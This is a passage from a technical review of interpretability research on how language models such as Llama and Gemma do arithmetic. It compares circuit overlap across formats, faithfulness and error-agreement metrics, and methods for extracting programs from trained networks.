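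The researchers compared loading with simpler predictors of correctness in Llama-3.1-8B. The best of these was the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In English, loading accounted for 11.0 per cent of the variation in correctness and entropy for 11.9 per cent. Entropy did better in Spanish (20.4 against 5.3 per cent) and Italian (11.1 against 6.0 per cent). Someone who only wants to know which answers to distrust could therefore use entropy, which doesn't require a circuit. But loading added information beyond entropy in all three languages, and it did at least as well as two probes trained on digit problems to predict correctness.

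When de Varda and colleagues selected problems so that Llama-3.1-8B got 80 per cent right in each format, the circuit from any format, not just digits, predicted correctness in every other, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. Circuits found only on digit problems the model got wrong didn't predict correctness in English, and predicted it only weakly in the other two languages. But these circuits may be noisier, because they came from 400 problems, compared with 1,600 for the circuits found on problems it got right.

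### Symbols, code and word problems

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that its three Llama models use largely the same neurons for arithmetic in symbols, Python code and word problems. The researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers separately for each format, then kept those that appeared on all three lists.

The overlap between formats peaked at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and then fell as the lists got longer. The most important neurons are therefore the most widely shared, and those further down the list are more specific to one format. If the formats shared only a large pool of general-purpose neurons, the overlap should have kept growing.

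In a keep-only test of the shared neurons, the researchers replaced the activations of all other late-layer neurons with averages. For addition and subtraction, performance approached that of the full model when the lists contained 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division recovered more gradually. In a knockout test, they replaced only the shared neurons' activations, and performance fell quickly. Replacing those of the same number of random neurons made little difference. Together, the tests show that the later layers depend on the shared neurons in all three formats.

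The tests provide less evidence about how the model initially processes the question, because they leave the earlier layers and all the attention heads intact. The study cites earlier work on a small set of attention heads that route the operands in plain sums but are not enough for word problems or code. Different kinds of questions could therefore reach the same late neurons by different routes.

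It is less clear whether a shared neuron follows the same rule in each format. The researchers applied Nikankin and colleagues' labelling program to the shared neurons in each format, then grouped the labels into families such as "result range" and "operand pattern". In Llama-3-8B, the labels matched exactly across all three formats for only 30.6 per cent of the neurons on average, with 53.9 per cent for addition and between 20 and 25 per cent for the other operators. Exact agreement is a strict test because one neuron can have several labels. Shuffling the labels at random produced matches for only 1 to 5 per cent of the neurons.

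A more lenient measure, the average overlap between a neuron's labels in two formats, gives 0.75. For multiplication it gives 0.76, but shuffled labels give 0.57. The families are also so broad that a neuron favouring results from 150 to 180 in symbolic sums and from 600 to 630 in code would count as a perfect match under "result range". A specification has to state the interval, so even 53.9 per cent may overstate how many addition rules one could carry over unchanged.

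Many of the shared neurons have no label. The program labelled 594 of the 784 shared neurons for addition and 424 of the 768 for division.

### What a transplanted activation carries

The strongest evidence for a common circuit comes from copying the shared neurons' activations from a format where the model succeeded to one where it failed. This corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions, 80 to 85 per cent of failed multiplications and, when the activations came from a word problem, about 90 per cent of failed divisions. The researchers conclude that the formats use one circuit and that failures occur when its neurons have the wrong activations.

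But both runs have the same operands, so the transplant may just insert a finished answer. The experiment has a control for this, which copies activations from a sum with different operands. However, the paper's discussion of the results compares the matching-operand transplant only with a transplant of random neurons, which corrected almost nothing. That comparison shows that the choice of neurons matters, but not whether the chosen neurons calculate the answer or just carry it.

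The mismatched control would also need careful interpretation. Suppose activations from 250 - 13 in Python are patched into a failed run on 226 - 68. The answer shouldn't become 158 under either explanation, so a low correction rate would show only that activations from another correctly solved problem aren't enough to fix the error. The model's new answer would be more informative. If it is 237, the neurons carry a result that the model can write out whichever format it came from. The formats would then share an output stage, which is a useful finding but a smaller one than a shared calculation.

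A researcher could test for a shared calculation by copying only neurons that respond to a single operand. For example, they could copy the neurons that represent 68 from a word problem into a symbolic run on 226 - 13. An answer of 158 would mean that the rest of the symbolic circuit had subtracted the copied 68 from its own 226. The paper reports no experiment of this kind.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

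One study finds an overlap of 0.145 at best, while the other describes arithmetic as largely form-invariant. The numbers are closer than the conclusions. If the 784 shared addition neurons come from lists of 200 in each of 16 layers, as the description of the method suggests, they make up 24.5 per cent of each list. De Varda and colleagues' English circuits share about 25 per cent of their neurons with the digit circuits. (The first figure requires a neuron to appear in three formats and the second in only two, so the sharing between any two of the Llama formats is probably higher.)

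Some of the remaining difference comes from the formats. The researchers chose the three Llama models because these models have a single token for every number up to 999, so the word problems and code presumably contain digits. A model given "forty-four" first has to convert it to a number, and it may do this badly or late. However, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports that in five models circuit overlap depended more on the task than on whether a problem used numerals or spelled-out expressions, so spelling alone may not explain the low overlap.

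The selection of prompts probably matters more. The Llama study looked for neurons only on problems that the model answered correctly. De Varda and colleagues used all problems, and the median model gets 93 per cent of the Italian ones wrong, so its Italian circuit mostly describes how it produces wrong answers. Such a circuit would be expected to differ from one for digit sums, which are mostly correct. De Varda and colleagues could check this on their subset of problems with 80 per cent accuracy in each format, but they report only correlations with correctness for that subset. If the overlaps rose sharply there, most of the apparent difference between formats would be a difference between right and wrong answers.

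The two studies also used different cut-offs. De Varda and colleagues took the top 1 per cent of neurons from the whole network, while the other study took a fixed number from each late layer. Overlap peaked at 50 to 100 neurons per layer in the Llama models, so we can't determine how much two formats share from a single cut-off.

The studies' findings on failures are more consistent than their wording suggests. De Varda and colleagues say that arithmetic ability doesn't carry over to a new format when the circuit doesn't. But a low loading means that the digit circuit's neurons had little effect on that problem, which would also happen if the same neurons had the wrong activations. A specification's domain of validity therefore has to include the format. A rule extracted from sums in digits may still describe the right neurons when the sum is in Italian, but it would depend on those neurons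 firing.

### Operands of different lengths

Circuits can change even when the format and the operator stay the same. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. They used activation patching in Google's two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B and found different patterns of important attention heads for operands of equal length, sums with a one-digit operand, and all other sums. They call a sharp change between subtasks an algorithmic phase transition.

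The evidence is preliminary, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose the three groups after seeing how accuracy varied, but before comparing the circuits. They also patched only the attention heads, because they assumed that MLPs mainly retrieve facts. But Nikankin and colleagues found the calculation in the MLPs of Llama3-8B, so the changes in Gemma may be mostly in how the model collects the digits.

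*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) repeats the comparison with a more precise definition. It scores each of the model's roughly 79,000 connections by the average change in performance when that connection is ablated, rather than deciding which connections are in the circuit. It then ranks the connections for each subtask and calculates the correlation between the rankings. A model is stable on a task if this correlation, averaged over pairs of subtasks, stays above a chosen value for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers.

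At a threshold of 0.6, the 64 subtasks fell into about five families: operands of equal length, operands that differ by one digit, a longer first operand, a longer second operand, and a one-digit second operand. At a threshold of 0.4, there was only one family. The number of families therefore depends partly on the chosen threshold, and it starts to rise steeply near 0.6. Plotting the circuits with a method that doesn't use the threshold also separated the groups.

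Accuracy changed along with the circuits. For some pairs of operand lengths, swapping the operands changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and accuracy was usually higher with the longer operand first. Sun infers that the model doesn't treat addition as commutative, but a correct column procedure could also be less reliable in one order, because the order changes the distances between the digits it has to line up. Sun notes that different circuits may carry out the same procedure, and his measure would count them as different.

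A correlation over 79,000 rankings could also be modest even if two subtasks use the same important connections. If most connections have almost no effect, their order is largely noise, and they outnumber the few that matter. The correlation between two samples from the same subtask would be a useful baseline, but Sun doesn't report it for addition.

He also reports that a curve fits the decline in accuracy within a family almost perfectly (R² > 0.99). But the curve has three adjustable constants and each family he tested contains only eight accuracies, so a good fit is nearly guaranteed for any smooth decline. The gap between 12345 + 68 and 68 + 12345 is more useful for writing a specification, because it suggests stating each operand's length separately instead of giving one maximum for both.

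Whether a change of circuit is a fault depends on which queries the task treats as equivalent. In a smaller experiment, Sun tested phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on expressions built from True, False, "not" and "and". Adding brackets to an expression with only "not" does not change its value, but the model used a different circuit and its accuracy fell by 40 per cent. When the expression also contains "and", brackets can change the value, so a model should handle the bracketed and unbracketed versions differently.

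### The same parts doing different work

Research outside arithmetic offers more evidence on what it means when queries share components. Much of it uses one task, in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers traced a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small and concluded that the circuit finds the name that occurs only once.

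Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on sentences that repeat both names, where this procedure should fail. In two variants of these sentences, the model reused every component of the circuit and 92 and 85 per cent of its connections. However, the original circuit didn't reproduce the full model's behaviour, with faithfulness scores of 1.285 and 2.586, where 1 is a perfect match. Nainani and colleagues traced this excess to ablating the rest of the network. Neither the written procedure nor the isolated circuit therefore described what the model did on the new sentences.

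One component can also receive different information in different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits formed families according to the order of the names. A head that copies the answer appeared in both main families, but its input signals in the two families had negative similarity. In other cases, different heads carried nearly the same signal. Counting shared components would overstate the circuits' similarity in the first case and understate it in the second.

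How much rewording a prompt changes the circuit depends on which parts of the circuit are compared. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared connections and found almost no overlap between circuits for the same task written in different templates. In *Judge Circuits*, rewording the instruction changed the connections about as much as drawing new examples did, while renaming the labelled fields of the prompt reduced their overlap by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. Component overlap stayed above 45 per cent throughout. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared only the attention heads that represent which task to perform, and found that two styles of prompt shared 73 per cent of them on average.

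Even unrelated tasks can share all their large components. Li and Subramani found that the name task and a Boolean logic task had identical circuits in the Gemma-2 models under one attribution method. They found addition distinctive in most models only when they kept just the top 1 per cent of components.

Testing whether a circuit works on the other queries is more informative. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did this for variants of the same task and found that a circuit from one variant often failed on another. In that case, pooling the variants would produce a single circuit that mixes several mechanisms, and a specification written from it might not describe how the model handles any of the variants.

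### What the intersection leaves out

A researcher who has a circuit for each of 100 subtractions can combine them into one by taking the intersection, which keeps only the parts found in every circuit, or the union, which keeps every part found in any of them. Li and Subramani compromise by keeping the parts found in at least half of the circuits. Under one attribution method, requiring a part to appear in every example made the circuits so small that the overlap between tasks fell from about 0.38 to nearly zero.

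For a bag of heuristics, we can estimate what each choice discards. For the table, we assume that a rule belongs to a query's circuit exactly when it applies to that query, and that the queries are a random sample of the 45,451 subtractions between 0 and 300.

| Rule about the result | Subtractions covered | Share of all subtractions | Chance that 100 queries include none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
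| is even | 22,801 | 50.2% | practically zero |
| ends in 8 | 4,440 | 9.8% | 0.003% |
| is between 150 and 180 | 4,216 | 9.3% | 0.006% |
| ends in 64 | 411 | 0.9% | 40% |

The full intersection would contain none of these rules. If a rule had to appear in at least half the circuits, only the rule for even results would remain, and only by a narrow margin. The shared circuit would include the heads that copy the numbers, which every subtraction needs, and perhaps one or two broad rules. It could determine that the answer to 226 - 68 is even, but not that it is 158.

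The union of 100 circuits would almost certainly contain the first three rules and would have a 60 per cent chance of containing the fourth. It would also contain rules that play no part in most of the answers. Someone using it to explain 226 - 68 would need to know which rules fire on that subtraction, and adding more queries would lengthen the list without identifying them.

Most of the arithmetic studies average each neuron's effect over many prompts and keep the neurons with the highest averages. This is less strict than taking an intersection, but it still favours broad rules. A neuron for results ending in 64 matters in about one subtraction in 110, so its average effect is less than a hundredth of its effect when it fires. The Llama study partly avoids this by adding the standard deviation to the average when it makes its first shortlist, but its final ranking uses the average alone.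 Adding the standard deviation favours neurons with inconsistent effects, although the stated aim is to favour consistent ones. A neuron with an effect of 1 on one prompt in 100 scores about 0.11, slightly more than a neuron with an effect of 0.1 on every prompt.

Taking the intersection across formats is much safer than across sums. The number 158 lies between 150 and 180 whether the question is in symbols, code or words, so a range rule can appear on all three lists. The intersection mainly removes the part that processes each format, and the keep-only tests suggest that the rest is enough for addition and subtraction as long as the earlier layers remain in place. Researchers could therefore take the intersection across formats and the union across sums, if the model's accuracy is similar in each format and they check the labels in each one.

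## Does a circuit that explains correct answers also explain wrong ones?

Combining the circuits from many subtractions would give more rules than any one circuit contains, but all the rules would come from problems the model gets right. Nikankin and colleagues searched for heuristic neurons only on correctly answered prompts and scored the result by the logit of the right answer. Suppose a neuron pushes Llama3-8B towards the wrong answer 168 on 226 - 68 and doesn't help on other prompts. The search gives no reason to keep this neuron, and neither does the score, because the logit ratio is 1 whenever the right answer has the highest logit, however small its lead.

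If the full model answers 168 and the circuit alone gives the correct answer, 158, the circuit has failed to reproduce the model's error. Someone using the circuit to predict which sums the model gets wrong would miss this one.

### Scoring the mistakes separately

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured how often this happens. They gave each prompt a fixed list of candidate answers and took the candidate with the highest logit as the choice of the model or circuit. They then divided the prompts into those the full model gets right and those it gets wrong, and calculated the circuit's agreement with the model on each group. On the wrong prompts,

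error agreement = prompts where the circuit gives the model's wrong answer / all prompts the model gets wrong.

If the model answers 168, a circuit that answers either 158 or 178 disagrees with it. To distinguish these cases, the researchers suggest also reporting how often the circuit gives any wrong answer.

One of their tasks was the name task in GPT-2 small, which reduces to a choice between two names. The model chose the wrong one in 884 of 100,000 test prompts. In another task, a four-layer transformer had to choose from 14 candidates for the next argument name in the description of a Python function. It got 35 per cent wrong.

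For each task, they tested a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand and circuits found by three automatic methods. ACDC goes through the connections one at a time and removes each one whose removal barely changes the output, EAP-IG ranks connections using gradients, and Edge Pruning trains a switch for each connection. All three were set up to match the model's full output distribution, whether the model was right or wrong, without using the correct answers. For the results in the table, they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values.

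| Task | Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement on correct prompts | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | found by hand, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| | ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| | Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| | EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Arguments | found by hand, 8 heads | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
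| | ACDC, 52 connections | 0.990 | 74.8% | 37.2% |
| | ACDC, 129 connections | 0.729 | 67.7% | 53.3% |
| | EAP-IG, 500 connections | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |

In the name task, all four circuits reproduced fewer than half of GPT-2 small's errors, which is worse than tossing a coin. On most prompts where the model chooses the wrong name, the circuit chooses the right one. The hand-found circuit's implied accuracy is about 99.4 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent for the whole model. The two agree on 98.8 per cent of all prompts, but that figure is high only because errors are so rare.

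The argument task is the exception, because the EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers, even though it had the lowest faithfulness of the four circuits. The two circuits with nearly perfect faithfulness missed more than 60 per cent of the errors. Among the automatically found circuits, those with more connections reproduced more of the errors in this task, and in the name task the largest circuit also reproduced the most errors. This would make sense if errors depend on many small contributions that a compact circuit leaves out.

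### Subtraction in Llama-3.1-8B

Zhang and colleagues also tested subtraction, using EAP-IG circuits and prompts from a public benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B chose each answer from the whole numbers 0 to 99 and got 944 of 1,000 test problems right. They left out addition because the model made only seven errors on it.

The subtraction circuits are almost perfect by the benchmark's usual measures. One of these averages the distance from a faithfulness of 1 over circuits that keep between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the connections. Subtraction scores 0.0036, where zero is best. But the average weights each range of circuit sizes by its width, so circuits with more than 50 per cent of the connections account for half of the weight, and those with under 1 per cent account for less than 1 per cent of it. If the larger circuits were perfect, the score could be 0.0036 even with an average faithfulness of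 only 0.6 among the smallest ones. This matters because a description that a person could read would have to come from a small circuit.

The researchers plot agreement on the 944 correct and 56 wrong problems against circuit size, but do not give the numerical values. The experiment shows that a subtraction circuit can have excellent faithfulness. However, 56 errors are too few to estimate precisely what share of Llama's errors the circuit reproduces. If a circuit reproduced 28 of them, for example, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 37 to 63 per cent.

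### Why a circuit might correct the model

A circuit may preserve fewer errors than correct answers because errors tend to occur when the model's two highest logits are close, so a small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by pairing each error with a correct answer that had nearly the same gap between those logits. On science questions from the ARC-Challenge test, a circuit with 2 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's connections preserved 80.0 per cent of all correct answers. After matching, it no longer preserved correct answers better than errors (46.7 per cent against 54.9 per cent). In the name task, the difference remained after matching, with the hand-found circuit agreeing with the model on 94.9 per cent of the correct prompts and 14.8 per cent of the errors.

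Matching leaves one asymmetry between correct answers and errors. GPT-2 small usually favours the right name by a wide margin, so it makes an error only when something unusual about a prompt favours the wrong one. A circuit that keeps the usual influences and averages out the unusual ones will give the right name, which counts as agreement with the model on a narrowly correct prompt but as disagreement on an error. The asymmetry should be weaker where errors are common, as in the science questions, because the typical margin is smaller. Llama-3.1-8B gets about 6 per cent of the subtractions wrong, an error rate closer to that of the name task, so its subtraction circuits might also correct many of its errors.

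*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied a different task, closing one to four nested brackets in a line of code, and found components that favour the right answer more reliably than the whole model does. In CodeLlama-7B, one attention head on its own picked the right number of brackets almost every time, while the full model averaged 96 per cent. Most other components were reliable only for some numbers of brackets and added noise on the rest. Isolating the best head would therefore show how the model can succeed but not why it fails.

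Rai and colleagues then amplified the more reliable components, which raised accuracy on the bracket task from zero to about 100 per cent in some models. The same method improved Pythia-6.9B's arithmetic by up to 20.25 per cent. The arithmetic gain could mean that unreliable neurons outweigh reliable ones, or that support for right answers is weak, as Nikankin and colleagues suspected. Amplification would help in either case.

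Models can also represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. The probes in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* decoded both answers, and error detectors built on those probes were over 90 per cent accurate. A circuit selected because it supports right answers might include the signal for the right answer but omit whatever overrides it.

### Attempts to recover the errors

A shortage of errors in the discovery data can be only part of the reason circuits miss them. In the name task, errors made up only 135 of the 13,000 discovery prompts. But for Google's Gemma-2-2B on ARC-Challenge, they made up 38.4 per cent, and a circuit with 1 per cent of the connections preserved 80.3 per cent of the correct answers but still only 54.4 per cent of the errors.

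Zhang and colleagues tried several remedies. In a follow-up with ACDC on the name task, they gave errors half of the total weight during discovery. Error agreement rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, while agreement on correct prompts fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent. Using 500 errors and 500 correct prompts gave 44.2 per cent agreement on errors and 91.4 per cent on correct prompts. Because errors are rare in the test set, reweighting loses agreement on about 31 correct prompts for every error it recovers, and the balanced data loses it on about 23.

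Other remedies changed the replacement activations or the circuit's output. Taking replacement values from error prompts improved error agreement in the name task, but raising the wrong name's logit did at least as well. For a small Qwen model on ARC-Challenge, a fitted adjustment to each answer letter's logit raised error agreement from 38.5 to 62.8 per cent and agreement on correct answers from 59.3 to 70.3 per cent. Adjusting logits makes the circuit's answers more like the model's, but it doesn't identify which parts of the model produce the errors.

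### Restoring what the hand-found circuit left out

The most successful remedy was to put omitted components back. The hand-found circuit for the name task keeps all the MLPs and 26 attention heads, each at a particular position in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions, each a head at one position. They selected 63, using a score that rewarded reproducing errors and penalised losing correct answers or making the circuit much larger.

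On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, extending the circuit raised its agreement with the model on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent. Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34 to 98.93 per cent. The extended circuit therefore matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers. Random additions of the same structure reached between 17.3 and 41.3 per cent agreement on errors, so size alone does not explain the improvement. A constant push towards the wrong name, adjusted to lose the same number of correct answers, reached 20.4 per cent.

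The researchers also traced how the restored heads cause some of the errors. For the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is Sara, but the model answers Courtney. The original circuit contains heads that make the model less likely to copy the repeated name, and the restored heads pass these heads information about the object, here the bone. When the researchers inserted the altered signal into the original circuit, the circuit gave the same wrong answer on 120 of the 137 recovered errors.

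Replacing the information from the object's position with information from a version that said "snack" restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When the discouraging heads' output was held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through these heads. A separate group of first-layer heads altered the representation of the correct name, and transplanting these heads' effect reproduced 35 errors.

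This is strong evidence that the missing errors have causes a researcher can find. However, the 63 additions make the description much longer, more than tripling the number of head-and-position pairs. The loss of correct answers was also larger on a fresh set of 5,200 prompts, at 0.85 percentage points, above the 0.5 points the search was meant to allow. Zhang and colleagues limit their explanation to this circuit and its extension, and do not offer a general method for recovering errors. They regard reproducing errors as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, because a circuit could give the same wrong answer for a different reason.

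### The score also depends on the ablation

Error agreement depends on the method used to remove the rest of the network. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the rest of the network's activations with those from another prompt instead of with averages, the hand-found name circuit's error agreement rose from 15.2 to 40.6 per cent. Its agreement on correct prompts fell to 91.2 per cent, and its faithfulness fell from 0.956 to 0.644.

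Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already examined this dependence for the same circuit. Its discoverers reported that it recovers 87 per cent of the model's margin between the two names. Miller and colleagues found that removing connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100 per cent when they took the circuit's token positions into account. Scores were lower when they replaced the removed activations with activations from other prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token position. The score also depended on how many prompts were used to compute the averages.

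The percentage also depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after dividing. In an invented example, the model's margins on two prompts are 4.0 and −0.2, so it gets the second wrong. The circuit's margins are 3.5 and 0.3. Both pairs add up to 3.8, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100 per cent, even though the circuit gets the second prompt right and the model doesn't. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 87.5 and −150 per cent, which average about −31 per cent.

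Miller and colleagues argue that there is no best circuit for a set of prompts until someone specifies the ablation method. They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose program they know exactly. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection. Replacing its activation with one from another input preserves the information, so the circuit can omit the connection.

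The faithfulness of 0.96 for arithmetic in Llama3-8B is specific to how Nikankin and colleagues tested the circuit. They kept whole components and replaced the others with their averages over all the arithmetic prompts. Makou and colleagues warn that keeping all of a component's outgoing connections is a weaker test than keeping only the identified ones, because the component can then affect the output through connections outside the proposed circuit.

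A higher faithfulness score also does not guarantee a closer match to the model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edited circuits in controlled ways to produce pairs of equal size in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the intact model less well. For most tasks, it measured how well a circuit reproduced the model by counting how often their answers agreed, including when the model was wrong. The paper suggests that ablation changes the conditions in which a circuit operates, and that this change may affect one circuit less than another.

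### Bad cases behind a good average

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which circuits fail worst. They compared the outputs of model and circuit using KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they move apart. Over a million combinations of prompts and replacement activations, the name circuit's divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. The average is already large, so in this test the circuit's problems weren't confined to a few exceptions.

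Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when a romantic object appears. This fits with what Zhang and colleagues later found, that omitted heads carry information about the object. But some failures came from the replacement activations. Seven of the ten worst cases for a Python argument circuit used the same replacement prompt, which contained an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though it was not in the original prompt.

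A third circuit, which completes a span of years with a later year, matched the model much more closely. Its divergence never exceeded 5.31, and its most likely answer was the same as the model's even in its ten worst cases. A large divergence doesn't always mean a different answer, which is a reason to measure agreement on answers directly.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that extreme scores on single prompts are largely benign. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the model's effect, and the worst scores occur where the model's effect is close to zero. On one prompt, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections and around 80 for a larger one. The absolute difference between circuit and model was generally smaller on prompts where the model's effect was small.

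This is a good reason not to read such a score as a catastrophic failure. It is less reassuring for predicting errors, because a small absolute difference can change the answer when two candidates are nearly tied. The reply also doesn't apply to KL divergence or error agreement, since neither divides by the model's effect.

### What pruning could do to a bag of heuristics

In arithmetic, the contributions that a circuit omits could decide close sums in the same way. Suppose Llama3-8B answers 168 to 226 - 68, and that its neurons contribute the following invented amounts to the two logits:

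| | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons kept in the circuit | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Omitted neurons | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Full model | 10.1 | 10.3 |

The circuit alone outputs 158. On Nikankin and colleagues' measure, the model's score is 10.1 / 10.3 = 0.98 and the circuit's is 1. With an empty score of 0.40, the circuit's faithfulness is 1.03, slightly above perfect, even though it does not reproduce the model's error.

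The omitted neurons can together change an answer even if each has little effect. Keeping 200 of the 14,336 neurons in each of 16 layers leaves out 226,176. If each typically shifted the margin between 158 and 168 by 0.001 from its average, independently of the others, their combined effect would typically be about 0.5. That wouldn't change the answer to most sums, but it could for the close ones, which are the sums a user most needs to know about.

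This is an inference from the results on names, function arguments and brackets. None of the arithmetic studies reports the error agreement of labelled heuristic neurons, and the subtraction circuits of Zhang and colleagues connect attention heads and whole MLPs, so they don't distinguish individual neurons. The transplants in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* repaired most failed additions and subtractions. This gives some reason to expect a better result, because the important neurons may have carried the errors themselves. But the transplanted activations already favoured the right answer and may have outweighed the omitted neurons.

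A direct test would use the roughly 1,800 subtractions between 0 and 300 that Llama3-8B gets wrong. A researcher would keep the 3,200 important neurons, replace the other late-layer neurons' activations with their averages, and count how often the circuit gives exactly the same wrong number. With 1,800 errors, the measured rate would be accurate to within about 2.3 percentage points. The researcher would compare this rate with the circuit's agreement on correct sums with equally small margins, and repeat the test using activations from other sums instead of averages to see how much the choice of replacement matters. If the circuit reproduced few of the errors, the researcher could add neurons in order of importance until the errors returned. The number added would indicate how much longer a description of the model's actual behaviour must be than a description of how it gets sums right.

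## What form could a specification extracted from many narrow rules take?

A description that reproduces a model's errors may be too long for a person to read, but length matters less if a computer is going to run it. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose training a neural network on a task, extracting the algorithm it learned, and running only conventional code that comes with a proof. They argue that networks are powerful because they learn well, and that a trained network is only one of several ways to carry out a computation. Replacing it with ordinary software should therefore not reduce performance.

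Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has four steps: discover the algorithm, write the specification, produce code that meets it, and prove that it does. They want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. They consider having a language model write the code directly, or having a separate AI system examine the trained network's weights and translate them into code. They don't expect anyone to verify a language model itself, because its inner workings look "far too messy".

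The translation approach works only if the weights contain an algorithm compact enough to write down, and a bag of heuristics may not contain one.

### Programs from small recurrent networks

Researchers extracted simple state machines from neural networks as early as the 1990s, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process and produced Python code. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state (a list of numbers) from each step to the next:

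new state = *f*(old state, input)

output = *g*(new state)

MIPS has four steps:

1. Train networks of different sizes and look for the smallest that solves the task perfectly.
2. Simplify the weights with transformations that leave the network's behaviour unchanged, and round those that are almost whole numbers.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers. The network is now a finite state machine, which has a limited number of states and a table of which state follows which.
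4. Search for simple formulas that reproduce the table, and write them out as a program.

In a network that had learned to add binary numbers from examples alone, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. The extracted program performs column addition. At each column, it takes the two digits and the incoming carry, writes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are.

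MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 but missed 13 that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had excluded every task that the networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the networks had learned even the 30 tasks MIPS failed on. MIPS extracted a program for addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7, and for a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

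The method suits small networks with discrete states because it relies on exhaustive search. MIPS tries all 24 ways of assigning two-bit labels to four clusters, but there are about 21 trillion ways of assigning four-bit labels to sixteen. The clusters also have to be clean. Michaud and colleagues report that noise sometimes put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted it, and that some networks stored information in continuous quantities instead of separate states. The second problem would be extreme in Llama3-8B, because its answer depends on graded contributions from thousands of neurons within a single step.

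### Programs from transformers

One response is to build a transformer that is easy to translate into a program. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed one whose attention heads each learn to copy a single earlier value and whose MLPs consist of small units that typically read only two numbers. During training, they gradually forced these soft choices to become all-or-nothing. They then identified what each head copies and fitted a formula to each unit. The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks and 99 per cent accurate on binary addition, one of the four exceptions.

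In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small, ordinary transformers into equivalent programs in RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier tokens and combining them. The translation assumes that linear steps can replace the model's normalisation steps. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the translated program had 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then removed everything that made little difference to the output, leaving three lines that count the characters, turn the counts into scores and pick the highest.

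Whether a program could be extracted depended on how well the model handled inputs longer than those in training. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They counted an extraction as successful if the program gave the same output as the model on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

| Tasks | Models that handled longer inputs | Of these, successfully extracted | Models that did not | Of these, successfully extracted |
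|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the other models may rely on heuristics for which no short program exists. Part of the difficulty is simply that a program must also match the model on long inputs, including any mistakes it makes there. But some models still had no short program when it only had to match them on the trained lengths, where they performed well. These models are the closest parallel to Llama3-8B, which adds numbers up to 300 well but may have no compact procedure for doing so. The parallel is weak evidence, because an extraction can also fail when the linear approximation is poor or an MLP is hard to split into parts.

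The 90 per cent threshold would also be too lenient for arithmetic, because a program that always added correctly would agree with Llama3-8B more often than that.

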